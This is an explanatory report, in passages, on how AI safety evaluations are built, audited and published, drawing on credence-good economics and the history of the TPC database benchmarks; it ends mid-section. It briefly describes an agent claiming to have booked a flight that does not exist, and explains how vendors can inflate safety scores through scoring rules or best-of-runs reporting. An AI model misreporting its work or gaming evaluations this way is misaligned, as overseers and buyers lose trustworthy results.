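# Published Specifications and Third-Party Reproducibility in AI Safety Measurement

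## AI safety measurement tools and the companies that supply them

An AI safety measurement tool is a set of test questions, software and grading rules that turns the behaviour of an AI system into a result, usually a number, about how safe the system is. AI developers build these tools to test their own products, and a young industry of consultancies, software firms, nonprofits and government institutes builds them to test products made by others. Buyers choose products partly on the results, though few of them see the test. A vendor can open the test to scrutiny by publishing a full description and the code, and by letting outsiders repeat the measurement. The question of how much trust those steps justify arose with databases, breath-alcohol devices and election counts well before it arose with AI.

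Suppose a vendor reports that a chatbot gave harmful answers to 10 of 500 prompts, or 2.0%. A prompt is the text a user sends to the system. The vendor, which may be the chatbot's developer or a testing company, supplies the tool or the result and gains when people believe the result. The tool behind this example has a few parts, as it would in a real case.

### What is inside the tool

The 500 prompts are the test items. In a safety test, some ask for something plainly dangerous, and others may sound innocent but lead to harm. An item can also be a whole job for an agent, an AI system that works through many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the record of what an agent wrote from the state of the world after it finished. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but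 it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

The harness is the software that feeds the items to the AI system, gives it any tools it needs and records its answers. Evaluators can write their own or use a ready-made one, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute or Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. At this stage, someone also has to choose how much randomness goes into the wording of each answer (the "temperature"), how long the model may reason before it answers, and whether the safeguards that block dangerous replies are on. An agent also needs its own software to call tools and pass results back, and Anthropic points out that a test of an agent measures that software and the model together.

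The grader decides whether each answer counts as harmful. A simple program can do this by searching for fixed phrases. It is cheap and returns the same result every time, but it fails on wording that nobody foresaw. For example, it would pass a reply that opens with a refusal and then helps anyway. Human experts judge better but are slower and more expensive. Many evaluators therefore use a second AI model as the grader and give it a rubric, a written set of scoring levels with criteria for each. An AI grader can handle free text but may judge the same answer differently on different days. Anthropic recommends calibrating it against human graders. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, recommends the same. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union.

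The scoring rule turns the grades into one figure. With one answer per prompt, this is simple division. But AI systems give different answers to the same prompt, so evaluators often ask several times, and the same chatbot can then get very different scores under different rules. For example, if 50 of the 500 prompts each draw a harmful answer one time in five and the other 450 never do, asking every prompt once gives an expected 10 harmful answers, or 2.0%. Asking five times and averaging also gives an expected 2.0%. If the vendor instead counts a prompt as failed when any of its five answers is harmful, about 34 prompts fail, or 6.7%. If it counts a prompt as failed only when a majority of the five are harmful, about 3 fail, or 0.6%.

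What reaches the buyer is the report, and in its shortest form the report is just "2.0%". From that figure a reader cannot tell:

- which 500 prompts the vendor used, how it picked them, and whether the developer had already seen them;
- which version of the chatbot answered, and on whose servers (the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities);
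- which settings were in force, including the safeguards;
- who or what judged the answers, by which rubric, and how often a second judge would have agreed;
- how many times the vendor ran the test, and whether 2.0% is the only result, an average, or the most flattering of several.

Under the network's guide, evaluators should record the model version, the provider, the settings, the exact version of the code, and full logs of both the tested model and any AI judge. The guide mainly covers capability tests and excludes tests of a model's tendencies, but these records apply to both kinds of test.

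### Who supplies the results and who relies on them

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has published an unusually detailed count of suppliers. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms were selling AI assurance (roughly, the business of showing that AI systems deserve trust) and that together they added £1.01 billion to the economy. Only 84 specialised in assurance. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that had adopted AI and worked on assurance in-house. The count excluded nonprofits and universities because they do not sell services.

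The figure of 524 probably overstates how many firms could produce something like the 2.0%. DSIT separated the advice and training these firms sell from their technical tools for assessing AI systems, and numbers come mostly from the tools. The forecasts deserve even less weight. DSIT estimated in 2024 that the market could pass £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later, its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the figure at over £18.8 billion, using different assumptions.

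In the roadmap, DSIT called the quality of assurance "currently unclear". Certificates for assurance skills existed, but the UK's national accreditation service had not accredited any of the issuers. Outside assurance firms made up a fairly small part of the market. The government promised £11 million for new assurance methods, as well as a consortium to turn assurance into a profession. BCS, the British professional body for computing, now chairs the consortium, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). In the related field of AI security services, DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* gives the number of firms as 66 in the 2025 study and 111 in the 2026 one.

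*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from the AI governance organisation Fathom, quotes Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, on the state of the trade: "It's still the Wild West." Brown says clients cannot tell which firms are able to do the work. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a company that builds evaluation infrastructure, says she has to work out with every client what would count as a good result. This tailors the test to the client, but a 2.0% result from one firm may not be comparable to a 2.0% result from another.

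Outside testing became a prominent issue at the companies with the most advanced AI models in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside these companies, with nearly the same access as the companies' own risk teams. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reported that month that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators. Some organisations that study these models, such as the research lab Transluce, are nonprofits. Governments also supply measurements. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen,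 beginning with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*).

The people who rely on the results are more varied. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and the engineers who build AI into other products; Fathom adds regulators, insurers and the public. Lawmakers in California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits compulsory, according to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Few of these people will read the log files. In DSIT's focus groups, 35 members of the public judged technology by shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark.

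### Evaluation, audit, assurance, and who counts as a third party

The industry uses the words "evaluation" and "benchmark" loosely. In the simplest sense, an evaluation is the test itself, such as sending a model 500 prompts, grading its answers and calculating a score. Chowdhury wants "evaluation" to cover more, including choosing what to test and analyzing the results, and would call the test alone a benchmark.

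An audit compares the auditor's findings with requirements set beforehand. If a contract caps a chatbot's harmful answers at 3%, an auditor can run a new evaluation or reuse an existing one to check whether the chatbot meets the cap.

Assurance is the work of giving others justified confidence in a claim about an AI system. The UK government defines it as "measuring, evaluating and communicating" trustworthiness. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* emphasizes "justified trust", meaning trust with demonstrable grounds. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) treat audit as one large part of assurance. In their account, an audit examines a system's outcomes to find faults, mostly after release, while assurance also examines how people built the system and continues throughout its life. For the 2.0% figure, assurance would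 mean asking how the vendor chose its prompts as well as whether it counted correctly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers call all of this auditing.

"Third party" causes more trouble because it appears in sales material and its definitions conflict. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the vocabulary of two international standards bodies, classifies checks by the checker's interest in the product. A first-party check comes from the product's provider or a consultant under the provider's control. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest, such as a purchaser, or a regulator acting for consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) classifies reviewers by contract instead. An auditor hired by the AI company is a second party, and only a reviewer with no contract with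 the company is a third. Kim and colleagues count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party.

If the chatbot's developer pays an audit firm to check the 2.0% figure, the firm is a second party under Groves and colleagues' definition and a third party under Kim and colleagues'. It is also a third party under the ISO/IEC definition if the developer does not control it. A buyer who reads "third-party tested" on a product page cannot tell which definition the vendor means.

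The most workable definition of a third party, which stays close to the ISO/IEC one, is a checker that is neither the supplier nor the customer of the system or tool being checked. An assurance firm that tests a chatbot with its own software is therefore a third party for the chatbot but not for the software, which somebody else has to check. The definition includes paid auditors, whose independence then depends on their terms of work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would among other things forbid any payment that depends on the findings.

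### Publishing a measurement and repeating it

A vendor that wants outsiders to check the 2.0% can publish a specification, a written statement of what the tool measures and how, complete enough for a stranger to build the measurement. Completeness is hard to achieve. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of tests for coding agents, which found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looked in one particular place. An agent could therefore do the task and still fail. A specification for the 2.0% would need the prompts or an exact method of drawing them, the chatbot version, the settings, the number of attempts, the rubric and the scoring rule.

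Verification code is published software that lets an outsider recalculate or rerun a reported result. At a minimum, it supports recomputation, which means recalculating the score from the recorded outputs without running the AI system again.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, defines three established terms for running a test again. *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) defines repeatability as the same team getting the same measurement with the same procedure and measuring system. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines reproducibility as a different team getting the same result with the original team's materials, and replicability as a different team getting it with materials "which they develop completely independently". ACM used these last two terms the other way round until 2020, when it swapped them to match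 the rest of science, so older computing papers may use the opposite definitions.

| Term | Who does it | What they use | What it looks like for the 2.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Anyone with the records | The 500 recorded answers, the grader and the scoring rule | They grade the stored answers, find 10 harmful and divide by 500 |
| Repeatability | The vendor | Its own tool, unchanged | It sends the same prompts to the same chatbot version a day later and again gets about 10 harmful answers |
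| Reproducibility | Another team, such as a university lab | The vendor's prompts, harness, grader and scoring rule | The lab runs the vendor's tool on the same chatbot version and gets about 2.0% |
| Replicability | Another team | The specification, and a tool the team builds from it | The lab writes its own prompts and software and gets a result consistent with 2.0% |

The word "about" in the table needs to be quantified. ACM's definitions all require the second measurement to agree "with stated precision", and a vendor that publishes only the figure 2.0% has not stated a precision. If a lab reruns the test and finds 7 harmful answers, or 1.4%, nobody can tell whether the result confirms or contradicts the vendor's figure until someone works out how much the score varies by chance.

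## The argument for publishing how a tool measures

If a vendor reports 2.0% harmful answers and then releases its prompts, code and scoring rule, the figure is as accurate as it was before. Any extra trust has to come from how publication affects people, because the vendor may take more care and outsiders can examine the method. The argument for publishing has five premises.

1. Buyers cannot see the quality of a safety measurement, even after they have bought it and relied on it.
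2. Vendors gain from numbers that favour them.
3. Publishing the method makes a check affordable for outsiders.
4. Some outsider will then check.
5. An error that a checker discovers will cost the vendor.

So a buyer should trust a safety figure more if the vendor has published how it got the figure.

The conclusion is only comparative, so some published figures can still be wrong and some unpublished ones right. This partly weakens the better-known objections. But the argument needs all of its premises to hold, so making figures easy to check matters little if nobody checks them.

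### Lemons and credence goods

The premise about buyers comes from economics. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) modeled a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers know only the average. His example was used cars ("lemons" are bad ones). Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality, so both could gain from a sale. But at a price of p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The cars on offer therefore have an average quality of p/2, which is worth only 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer. Cutting the price does not help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them, so no cars sell at any price.

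The same thing can happen to safety tests if careful ones cost more. Suppose half the vendors spend $100,000 on a careful test that is worth $150,000 to a buyer, and half spend $20,000 on a careless one worth $30,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $90,000. The careful vendors cannot cover their costs, so they leave, and the price falls to $30,000 or less. Akerlof's general point is that a seller who offers good quality raises the average for all sellers, so the reward goes mainly to the whole group and only slightly to that seller.

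A used-car buyer eventually learns how good the car is. Economists call wine an experience good because drinking it reveals its quality. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot readily judge even after using them. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how a customer's worry continues after the repair is done and the bill is paid.

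*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) separates two definitions of "credence good". In the first, customers can tell whether the problem went away but not which treatment they needed, as with car repairs. In the second, customers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with organic food or tuna from dolphin-friendly boats.

Like the tuna, a safety measurement is hard for the buyer to check. A year of using the chatbot will not show whether 2.0% was close to the truth, because customers do not send the 500 test prompts and many of those who receive a harmful answer never report it. Other numbers are easier to judge. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) recalls that Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from web searches, at one point predicted more than double the true proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness.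 Anyone with the official counts could see that error without Google's code, but there is no official count of a chatbot's harmful answers.

Vendors gain from favourable numbers, and there is evidence from other trades that experts act differently when they stand to gain. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies that build and sell AI systems also play a key role in designing and promoting the evaluations.

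However, alarming findings about what a model can do may also benefit its developer, because they suggest a powerful product. Developers have used such findings for publicity, according to Leicht in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. A checker therefore has to look for errors in whichever direction would benefit the developer, which may mean a score that is too high on a test of dangerous skills.

### When overstating pays

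Take a vendor that is thinking of overstating how safe a chatbot is. Let G be what it gains by doing so, p the chance that someone exposes it, and L what exposure would cost. Overstating pays only if

G > p × L.

With a gain of $1 million and a loss of $10 million, the break-even point is 10%. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is $500,000 and the vendor comes out $500,000 ahead. At 25% the expected loss is $2.5 million and overstating is a bad bet. (This assumes that the vendor keeps the $1 million even when caught. If it also forfeits the gain, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9.1%.)

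Publication acts on p by making a check cheaper. Suppose ten outside teams have the skill to check the vendor's figure. Without the vendor's files, a team has to write its own prompts and software, at a cost of perhaps $200,000, and there is only a 1% chance that any given team bothers. With the files, a rerun costs perhaps $5,000 and the chance rises to 5%. Suppose also that a team that checks catches the overstatement half the time. Then each team exposes the vendor with a probability of 0.5% before publication and 2.5% after it. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

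- before publication, 1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9%;
- after publication, 1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22.4%.

The expected loss rises from about $490,000 to about $2.24 million, so overstating is no longer profitable. These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. With four teams instead of ten, publication raises the chance of exposure to only 9.6%, which is too low to make overstating unprofitable. A fifth team raises it to 11.9%.

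The example probably understates the effect, because publication also makes a check more conclusive. If a lab writes its own 500 prompts and finds 4% harmful answers, the vendor can reply that the lab's prompts were harder. The vendor cannot make that reply if the lab used the vendor's published prompts.

Deterrence works only on vendors that know they are overstating their results. A vendor that mistakenly believes its grader is sound is not weighing the gains from overstating against the losses. Publication can still lead to a correction if an outsider finds the fault, but only after buyers have seen the wrong number.

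While publication is voluntary, a vendor's decision to publish is also some evidence that it is confident in its figure, because a vendor that expects a rerun to give a different figure has more to lose by publishing. That evidence disappears once a law or a large customer makes every vendor publish, but the deterrent remains.

### Reputation or liability instead

Markets can deal with hidden quality without requiring vendors to publish their methods. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences, and notes that disappointed customers can retaliate against a brand by no longer buying it. Perhaps it would be enough to make vendors liable for bad numbers, or to let their reputations suffer.

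Dulleck and colleagues tested several such remedies in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Each seller set prices for a high-quality and a low-quality treatment. The customer decided whether to buy without knowing which one was needed. The seller then learned the customer's need, chose a treatment and chose which price to charge. The experimenters switched four conditions on and off, for 16 combinations in all:

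- liability: the seller had to supply a treatment good enough to solve the problem;
- verifiability: the seller had to charge for the treatment actually supplied;
- reputation: customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before;
- competition: customers could choose among several sellers.

In theory, either liability or verifiability should have made the market efficient. In the experiment, liability made a crucial difference, verifiability made a minor one at best, and reputation had little influence. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability many sellers still supplied too little quality.

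This is a problem for the case for publication, though a smaller one than it looks. "Verifiability" in the experiment meant that customers could see which treatment they had received, and nobody repeated a measurement. Liability was also unusually perfect, because the experimenters knew what each customer needed and their rules stopped the seller from supplying less. A buyer who sues over the 2.0% figure, however, has to prove it wrong, which requires the prompts, the answers and the grading. A court might order the vendor to hand them over, but only after the buyer has come to suspect something.

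In the deterrence condition, liability raises L, publication raises p, and the vendor's risk is p times L. A liability of $50 million would deter the vendor if the chance of exposure were above 2%. But if the test is secret and its errors leave no visible trace, the chance may be lower than that.

Dulleck and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which reputation worked well. The experiment used an experience good, so customers could tell how a seller had treated them. Publishing the method makes a safety measurement somewhat more like an experience good. Most buyers still cannot judge the measurement themselves, but they can learn from somebody who has rerun it. A confidential check by an outside auditor might do the same, provided buyers have reason to believe the auditor.

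### Whether anyone looks

The weakest premise is probably that someone will check. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the standard counterexample, the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, public security software that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. The flaw entered the code in 2011, and nobody identified it until 2014. Thousands of skilled computer scientists worked with the code and many businesses had reason to want it sound, but each also had reason to hope that somebody else was reading it.

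Kemper and Kolkman conclude that openness achieves little without a "critical audience". They argue that an organisation can share all its documents, procedures and code and still not be transparent if the relevant people do not understand them. In the example with ten teams, if each team's chance of checking stays at 1% after publication, publishing has changed only the vendor's reputation for openness.

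Heartbleed is a somewhat unfair comparison, because a misreported score is easier to catch than a security flaw, which can have no visible effect until somebody sends the program an unusual input. If the vendor has published the 500 answers and only 480 of them deserve the grade they got, a person who regrades them will notice, but somebody has to do that regrading.

A better reply is that checkers need not look at everything. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains that the software that picks tax returns for audit includes some randomness so that no evader can be sure of escaping. The same would work for safety figures. Suppose an outside body picks one result in five at random after publication, and catches 60% of the overstatements it checks. The chance of exposing an overstatement is then 12%, just above the 10% that the example requires. The vendor must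 not be able to predict or influence which results are picked.

But this repair changes the premise from "someone will check" to "someone has the job of checking", and that person needs a budget. Experience with database benchmarks supports the change, because a public test that nobody policed went badly there.

### Reading the code and acting on it

Kroll and colleagues are better known for challenging the view that transparency would make software accountable when it makes decisions about people, such as who gets a visa or a tax audit. They argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient.

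Publishing a tool's source code is not enough to let outsiders verify its results. Most people cannot read code, and even experts struggle to predict from it how a program will behave. The Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, rewards malicious code that looks innocent to other programmers. Back doors went unnoticed for years in products including Juniper's NetScreen security devices, despite expert review. In machine learning, the source code reveals how a system learned but not the rule it learned. People may also doubt that the published rule was the one used. And if a program involves chance, its operator can run it repeatedly and keep the result they prefer.

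Reporting only the best of several runs is a real danger for safety figures. For the chatbot that fails one time in five on 50 of the prompts, a single run gives about 2.0%, but the best of twenty runs would typically give about 1.0%. A vendor could publish a flawless tool and report the 1.0%, and reading the code would not reveal that the other runs had been left out.

Running the tool might show that the vendor's figure was very lucky, since an outsider who reruns the test will usually get something nearer 2.0%, and a few more runs will strengthen the evidence. The objection is strongest when people can only read what is published, but they can also run verification code. Kroll and colleagues themselves say that inspecting a program and testing it often work well together. A harness and a scoring rule are also easier to check because they are ordinary programs with a narrow job. But an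 AI grader is as opaque as any other machine-learning system, so the vendor has to release the grader's recorded judgements, or name the exact model, for a check to mean much.

The claim that disclosure is not necessary rests on cryptographic methods that let an operator prove it followed a fixed rule without revealing the rule. If those methods work for safety tests, a buyer should not dismiss every secret test as untrustworthy. The argument for publication requires only that publishing raises the chance of catching an error, not that all secret tests are untrustworthy.

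Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* goes further and questions whether seeing into a system lets people govern it. The article lists ten limitations of transparency. One is that an organisation can hide what matters by disclosing too much, for example by answering a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. Requiring a specification that outsiders can use to reproduce the measurement partly addresses this, because a heap of files would not meet the requirement.

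A more serious limitation is that transparency may not bring the power to change what it reveals. Exposure only works on those who can be shamed, and if bad practices continue after everyone knows about them, the public may become more cynical. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information and have so far withstood calls for openness.

With this objection, critics dispute the premise that a discovered error will cost the vendor, and the arithmetic supports them. If exposure costs $500,000 and overstating brings in $1 million, overstating is profitable even when exposure is certain, and publishing will not change that.

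The $10 million loss in the example was an assumption. Akerlof calculates a cost of dishonesty, but only for the whole market in his model. In a real market, too, innocent vendors would bear part of the loss, because buyers who cannot tell vendors apart will trust all of them less. A public record of whose figures failed a rerun would shift more of the loss to the vendor responsible. A contract would do the same. If it caps harmful answers at 3% and a rerun gives 5%, the buyer can invoke the clause. Publication supplies the evidence, but the penalty has to come from the contract, a regulator or a customer willing to leave.

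### Verifiable claims, and evaluations as marketing

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) made an early version of this argument for AI in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles by then, but outsiders could seldom tell whether anybody followed them. Brundage and colleagues observe that air passengers trust a manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, not because of its publicity about safety. They therefore argue that AI developers should make verifiable claims, which they define as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear". "Our chatbot gave harmful answers to 10 of these 500 prompts, under these settings" would qualify, but "Our chatbot is safe" is too vague.

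Several of the report's ten recommended mechanisms fit the deterrence condition. Computing power for academics lowers the cost of checking. Bounties for finding bias and safety flaws pay people to check, and third-party auditing gives someone the job. General publication is not among the ten. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to protect trade secrets, personal data and systems that others could misuse, and would give auditors privileged, secured access instead. They also concede in a footnote that verification alone is not enough, since some important claims cannot be verified and governments and standards bodies still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

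On auditing, they asked only for a task force to research the options. OpenAI, where two of the five lead authors worked, said it would look to adopt several of the ten mechanisms. Almost six years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) set out a fuller scheme for third-party audits of the leading AI companies, with graded levels of assurance.

Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI evaluations serve as marketing and lend companies authority they have not earned. A technical standard gets its authority from experts and affected groups negotiating until they agree, usually through a recognised body, whereas any company can release an evaluation without such agreement. Other industries use evaluations to check products against existing standards, but in AI, evaluations come first and stand in for the missing standards. Because there is little agreement on which tests are appropriate, a company can choose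 the ones that suit it.

A buyer could still fall into this trap even if all five premises hold. If the vendor publishes its 500 prompts and ten labs rerun the test and all get about 2.0%, the vendor can advertise an "independently reproduced safety score". The arithmetic would be sound, but nobody outside the company would have chosen the prompts or decided that 2.0% was low enough. Publishing the test may make it look more widely accepted than it is.

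A defender of publication can reply that critics need the prompts to see what the vendor left out, and that a vendor can advertise a secret test in the same way and face less criticism. That seems right, but it does not fully answer the objection. If a vendor's test omits all questions about self-harm, for example, rerunning it would expose no error, because the vendor measured exactly what it said it measured. Abdu and Jacobs want experts in the relevant harms, and the people affected, to help decide what a test should measure, but publishing the test does not give them that role.

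Leicht worries instead about results that nobody acts on. When a model is released despite an alarming result, either the result shows a present danger and the release is a scandal, or it shows only a trend and the alarm is overdone. Either way, evaluators lose credibility and everyone gets used to doing nothing. This would gradually weaken deterrence, because every ignored result lowers the loss that the next vendor expects. Leicht wants evaluations to lead to explicit recommendations, ranging from "do not release" to "release without limits", which need not come from the evaluators. A vendor could do a version of this by stating in its specification, before it runs the test, which score would stop the release.

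## Published specifications: how database vendors came to be audited

A vendor that commits to a passing score before a test can still manipulate the test to reach it. Database companies often did this in the 1980s. They marketed their systems on a single number, transactions per second, where a transaction is a small unit of work such as recording a bank deposit. From 1985 anyone could read how to run a sound test, but vendors kept publishing figures that few people believed. Their industry body, the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), then added a series of safeguards, each to address a failure that the earlier ones had not prevented.

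Insiders wrote most of this history. The fullest account is *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998), by Kim Shanley, whose public relations firm administered the TPC. It describes the failures openly, but its praise for the repairs warrants more caution.

### A public test that nobody policed

In 1973 a large bank wanted to buy a system that would put 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts online and handle 100 transactions per second. One vendor bid $5 million and another $25 million, or $50,000 and $250,000 for each transaction per second. A test based on this kind of work, known inside IBM as TP1, later became public, and by the mid-1980s vendors were quoting TP1 results in their marketing. TP1 submitted transactions in batches and left out the network and the pauses of real users, which inflated the speeds. It was also poorly defined, and nobody supervised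 it.

Jim Gray, a database researcher at the computer maker Tandem, wrote a better test, called DebitCredit. It appeared in the trade magazine *Datamation* on April 1, 1985, in a condensed version of *A Measure of Transaction Processing Power* (Anon, 1985). Gray used the name "Anon et al" to share the credit with two dozen contributors and to protect those who worked for vendors. The main requirements were these:

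- Each transaction updates a customer's account, a teller's record and a branch's record, adds a line to a history file and sends a reply to a terminal.
- 95% of transactions take less than one second.
- The database grows with the speed that the vendor reports, so 100 transactions per second requires 10 million accounts and 10 per second requires 1 million.
- The vendor states what the hardware and software cost over five years, including maintenance.

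The rule about size required an account file of about 1 gigabyte at 100 transactions per second, when a typical computer had 2 to 4 megabytes of memory. Without the rule, a vendor could have shrunk the file until it fitted into memory and avoided most of the slow work of reading disks. Gray added the rule to prevent this, according to *Not just correct, but correct and fast* (DeWitt and Levine, 2008).

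Industry commentators praised DebitCredit, but Shanley writes that it did little to curb bad benchmarking. Vendors often deleted key DebitCredit requirements to improve their results. Some published figures for TP1, some for DebitCredit and some for their own interpretation of either. A buyer who saw a DebitCredit figure in an advertisement could not tell which requirements the vendor had kept.

### What a complete specification has to settle

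On August 10, 1988, the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the TPC. In November 1989 it published its first test, TPC-A, which was DebitCredit with the missing details specified. Gray's paper had defined DebitCredit in about two pages. The third revision of TPC-A, which the TPC (1994) issued in June 1994, was more than 40 pages long.

The extra length covered questions that an honest engineer might have answered differently from the author, and that a dishonest one would have answered to suit the vendor. A complete specification must let a stranger build the measurement, and it must also let two people who disagree about whether a particular run complied settle the matter by reading it. A stranger could more or less build DebitCredit from Gray's paper, but the paper left plenty of room to argue about whether a vendor had run the test properly. The table lists what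 TPC-A fixed, with a rough counterpart for the vendor that reports 2.0% harmful answers from a chatbot.

| Matter to settle | TPC-A's answer | Counterpart in the chatbot test |
|---|---|---|
| The unit of work | One bank transaction, step by step | The prompts, or an exact method of drawing them |
| What must stay switched on | All protections against lost or garbled data | The safeguards that ordinary users get |
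| Size | 10 tellers and 100,000 accounts per transaction per second | The number of prompts and of attempts at each |
| The mix of inputs | At least 15% of transactions involve another branch's account | The share of prompts for each kind of harm |
| Scoring | 90% of transactions take less than two seconds, and no extrapolation | The rubric and the scoring rule |
| Duration | 15 minutes to an hour at a steady pace | The number of full runs, with every run reported |
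| The boundary of the tested system | Which machines count, and which only imitate users | The chatbot version, its provider and the harness |
| Evidence | A public report with code and settings | Logs, code and the grader's judgements |

The members of the TPC had to agree on all this, and they did not make every rule stricter. DebitCredit required 95% of transactions to finish within one second, and TPC-A relaxed that to 90% within two. TPC-A was stricter about cost, requiring the price to include the terminals.

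In August 1990 the TPC published a second test, TPC-B, which again left out the network and terminals. Opponents argued that this would make speeds look artificially high and prices artificially low. Supporters, including makers of servers and database software, said the test was closer to what their customers bought. They won, which shows that a complete specification can still suit the people who wrote it.

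Some requirements also cannot be fully tested, however carefully the specification is written. Both tests required vendors to show that their systems protected data, for example by cutting the power and checking what survived. The TPC (1994) concedes in the TPC-B specification that no finite series of tests can prove such protection.

### Full Disclosure Reports

Under DebitCredit, a vendor could leave out a requirement without anybody noticing. TPC-A required every result to come with a Full Disclosure Report, a public document that described, clause by clause, how the vendor had met each requirement in the specification.

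A report by the computer maker Silicon Graphics (1994) shows how detailed a published result could be. The company measured 2,049.71 transactions per second on a system that ran Oracle's database and cost $11,137,661, or $5,433.77 per transaction per second. The report's appendices contain the source code of the test program, the tunable settings and the code that simulated the users. It also lists the price of each item, including about $4.7 million for 20,840 terminals and their maintenance, which DebitCredit would have left out. To test recovery, the testers turned off the main power during a run, restarted the database and checked that every completed transaction was still there.

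The TPC wanted customers to be able to replicate a result from the report, but they rarely did. Gray's paper had already noted in 1985 that customers typically reported three to five times the vendors' costs and a small fraction of their speeds. In 2008, DeWitt and Levine wrote that customers "essentially never" reproduced vendors' results. This gap could exist without vendors lying, because their specialists spent months tuning one system for one task, while customers were busy getting theirs to work at all. Even so, a salesperson's figure was a poor guide to what a buyer would get.

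Cost was another obstacle. Few outsiders could afford to build an $11 million system to check someone else's result, so most checking meant reading the report. The people with the skill and motive to read hundreds of pages of settings worked for competitors.

### Challenges and advertising

Competitors began to complain as soon as the first results appeared in July 1990, and the TPC had no procedure for handling complaints. During 1990 and 1991 it gave its Technical Advisory Board the job of investigating challenges to results, which any company or member of the public could bring. The board made a recommendation, which the full council debated and voted on. If the council found a significant breach, it struck the result from the official list. By the time of a later test, TPC-D, vendors had to file their report before announcing a result, which then stayed under review for sixty days, according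 to the TPC's *Disclosure Requirements*.

Most members of the TPC were vendors, so they were judging each other. The TPC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* presents this as a strength, calling it "the foxes guarding the foxes". An inflated result takes sales from every competitor, so each of them has a reason to read the report closely. This makes it much safer to assume that somebody will check, which is the weakest premise in the case for publication. However, competitors have no such reason to object to a practice they all share. Buyers might have objected, but few of them joined the TPC.

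The procedure led some vendors to withdraw results. *Re: Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article* (Berenson, 1993), a newsgroup post by Hal Berenson of the computer maker DEC, mentions several withdrawals, made after technical rulings or after vendors found their own mistakes. DEC withdrew one of its own results because the TPC had clarified a rule after publication and a new run of the obsolete system would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

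By the spring of 1991 the official results were sound enough to advertise, but companies made claims that went well beyond what they had measured, a practice the industry nicknamed "benchmarketing". In June 1991 the TPC adopted Fair Use rules, which required publicity to stick to the facts, to leave out nothing essential and to take care not to damage the standing of the results. The TPC could order a company to retract a claim and could levy fines. Shanley says the rules stopped the blatant abuses, but admits that the press and users still thought the TPC too lenient. The problem had not disappeared by 2009, when the TPC fined Oracle over an advertisement, as Preimesberger (2009) reported in *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad*.

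### Oracle's discrete transactions

The next dispute was harder, because Oracle had disclosed what it did and had broken no rule. Version 7 of its database, announced in mid-1992, added an option called discrete transactions. Charles Levine of Tandem, a competitor, drew attention to it that August in a newsgroup post, *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* (Levine, 1992).

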